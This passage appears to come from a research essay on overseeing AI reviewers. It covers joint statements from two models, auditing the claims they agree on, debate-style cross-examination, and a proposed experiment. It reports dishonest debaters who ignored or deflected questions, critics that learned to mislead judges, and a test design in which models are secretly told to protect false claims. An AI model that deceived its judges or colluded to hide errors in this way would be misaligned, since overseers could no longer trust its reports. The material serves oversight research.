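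A program could find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept the same pair share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the test.

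Those models had to answer without reasoning first. Models that do reason first would probably contradict themselves less, so the check would find less. The check would also miss the mistake about the foundations, because two models that rely on the house plans will accept "at least a metre deep" and reject "less than a metre deep", and those answers are consistent.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to predict shared errors from the models' internal activity. When the detector was trained on similar questions, between 31 and 48 per cent of the agreed claims it rated most suspicious were wrong, compared with 5 to 18 per cent of agreed claims chosen at random. It was much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. It also requires access to both models' internals, which an AI company's customers usually don't have. The handler could use simpler signs, such as whether both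 models relied on the same document, and should keep some of her audit random because she can't predict every kind of error.

The handler can use the overlap between the two models' findings to estimate how many errors both missed, but the estimate will be too low if the models tend to notice the same things. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) discusses a 1975 formula by the mathematician George Pólya. If one proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the text contains roughly *ab*/*c* errors. Suppose a different report has 20 false claims and each model finds 10. If the models search independently, they should have about five in common, and the formula gives the correct total, 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. If they tend to notice the same things and have eight in common, the formula gives 12.5. The models have found 12 different errors between them, so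 the handler would think that almost none remained when there were eight more.

Researchers have audited real agreements between models. For *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), reviewers who did not see the existing labels rechecked 90 of the 1,400 on which two rounds of AI review had agreed, and changed two. The paper estimates that about 12 of the 1,400 are wrong, but warns that categories with no errors in the sample may still contain some. In *SynthAVE* (2026), an expert rejected 12 of 400 product labels on which AI systems agreed, or 3.0 per cent. The expert could see each label while deciding, which may have made it easier to accept. Both rates are lower than the six in 92 in the example, but Ding's science questions suggest that the rate could be much higher on harder material.

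The auditor also makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for this in its guarantees by including a rate at which the person carries out a check wrongly. Suppose the handler detects 80 per cent of the wrong claims she audits but also rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. In an audit of 10 claims, she would on average correct 0.52 errors and introduce 0.47. The new errors cancel almost all the benefit because right claims greatly outnumber wrong ones. She should overturn an agreed claim only on strong evidence, such as a measurement, and otherwise move it to the list of disputes.

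Handing the audit to a third model would save her time, but that model may have the same blind spots. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, neither a larger auditor nor one from a different model family made the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable.

### Questions from the judge

The handler now goes through the remaining disputes one at a time, along with any agreed claims that the audit put in doubt. As in a joint session, she asks both models the same question, lets each respond to the other, and alternates which model responds first.

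Alternating which model goes first is a simple precaution. The evidence on whether AI models gain more from speaking first or last is mixed, and Barnes and colleagues worried that either position could give an advantage. They had their debaters write at the same time, which people can't easily do in a courtroom. The program could hold back the first answers until both models are ready and alternate only the order of the replies. It could also rerun a session from the beginning in the opposite order and show it to a second judge. If the two judges often disagree, the order is probably affecting the result.

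The format doesn't guarantee useful answers. In Barnes and colleagues' early free-form debates, the dishonest side often ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or steered the discussion away from its own weak points. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most 10 minutes, but the early debates did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

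They later required debaters to either concede each objection or defend against it. The handler could impose the same rule. If one model objects that the regulation covers only trenches up to a metre deep, the other has to accept the point or quote the passage that contradicts it. She can then look up the passage herself. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that this check matters, since critics helped judges who tested an objection but not those who mostly repeated it.

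Rares expects engineers to answer carefully because a colleague can expose them on the spot and their reputations last beyond the case. For a model, by contrast, losing an argument has no consequences unless its developer uses the result in training. The model may then learn to give better answers, but it may also learn to mislead the judge, as the critics in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment did.

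As in debate, the handler can cross-examine an earlier copy of a model, started from the saved record of its first review. If Model A now accepts that the regulation doesn't apply, she can ask the earlier copy why it thought the regulation did. This should make it easier to see whether Model A's change of position answered its original reasons, although nobody seems to have tested whether such questioning helps a lay judge decide correctly.

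### An experiment to test the procedure

The procedure needs a direct comparison with simpler ones. Researchers could recruit people without relevant expertise, give each of them a report of 100 claims and an hour to mark every claim true or false, and randomly assign them to one of four methods:

| Method | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | One model's review; the judge can question that model |
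| Separate reports | Both models' sealed reviews, with no exchange or questions |
| Debate | One model's verdict on every claim and a second model's case against it; the judge can question both |
| Joint statement | The full procedure, with the audit and the questions |

The hour should cover everything the judge does, including auditing. Otherwise, the joint-statement group might do better only because it had longer to think. Judges using the other methods should have the same source documents and be free to check whatever they like. Each method should also get the same amount of compute. With separate reports, this compute could go toward running each model several times and taking a majority vote, which did as well as the Tribunal in Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment.

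The judges should be people, at least at first, because Carro and colleagues found that the same debates helped people but made some weaker models less accurate. In the consultancy group, the model should give the verdicts it considers right, because a consultant that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is too easy to beat. Separate reports may be the most serious competitor, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that showing judges two consultants' arguments was the strongest alternative to debate in an earlier study.

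Debate might expose a shared assumption that conferring on a joint statement would leave unexamined, because the second model has to attack every verdict, including those it would have agreed with. But it will also attack about 90 correct verdicts, and the judge may not be able to tell the good objections from the bad.

The researchers would plant the errors themselves so that they know the right answers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers several kinds, such as changing a "2.25×" speed-up to "2.5×" in a paper's summary, turning "performs comparably" into "consistently surpasses", or reversing the direction of a trend. A careful reader can catch these by comparing different parts of the document. The researchers should also include claims that accurately reflect a wrong source, like the house plans, and give judges some way to discover that the source is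 wrong. Otherwise the audit would have little chance to show its value.

Unlike Jiang and colleagues' test, this one must include the claims the models agreed on from the start. The main score would be the number of claims out of 100 that the judge marks correctly. The researchers should report errors separately for claims the models first agreed on, claims they first disputed, and claims on which a model changed its verdict. They should not reward a short list of disputes or a satisfied judge.

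The differences between methods could be small. Debate beat consultancy by about ten percentage points in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, but a gain that large is hardly possible when each model already gets 90 claims right. If judges' scores typically vary by four claims around their group's average, detecting a two-claim difference between two methods with 80 per cent probability would take about 63 judges per method, or 252 in all. The researchers would need somewhat more judges than this, because those who read the same report will tend to make the same mistakes. For the same reason, they would need many different reports, each used under all four methods.

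If the joint statement performed better, the result would not show which step had helped. Two more groups could test this separately, one using the procedure without conferral and the other without the audit. If removing conferral made no difference or improved accuracy, an overseer could drop it and use the time for more audits.

A final version should include dishonest experts. Jiang and colleagues assumed that their models were generally trying to find the right answer, and accepted that disagreement resolution is as vulnerable as debate when one of the models is not. The researchers could secretly instruct one model to protect five of the false claims, and in another set of reports instruct both models to protect the same five. The first set would test whether the dishonest model can persuade the honest one to give way. When both are dishonest, all five claims will appear in the joint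 statement as agreed, and the handler's only protection is her own checking.
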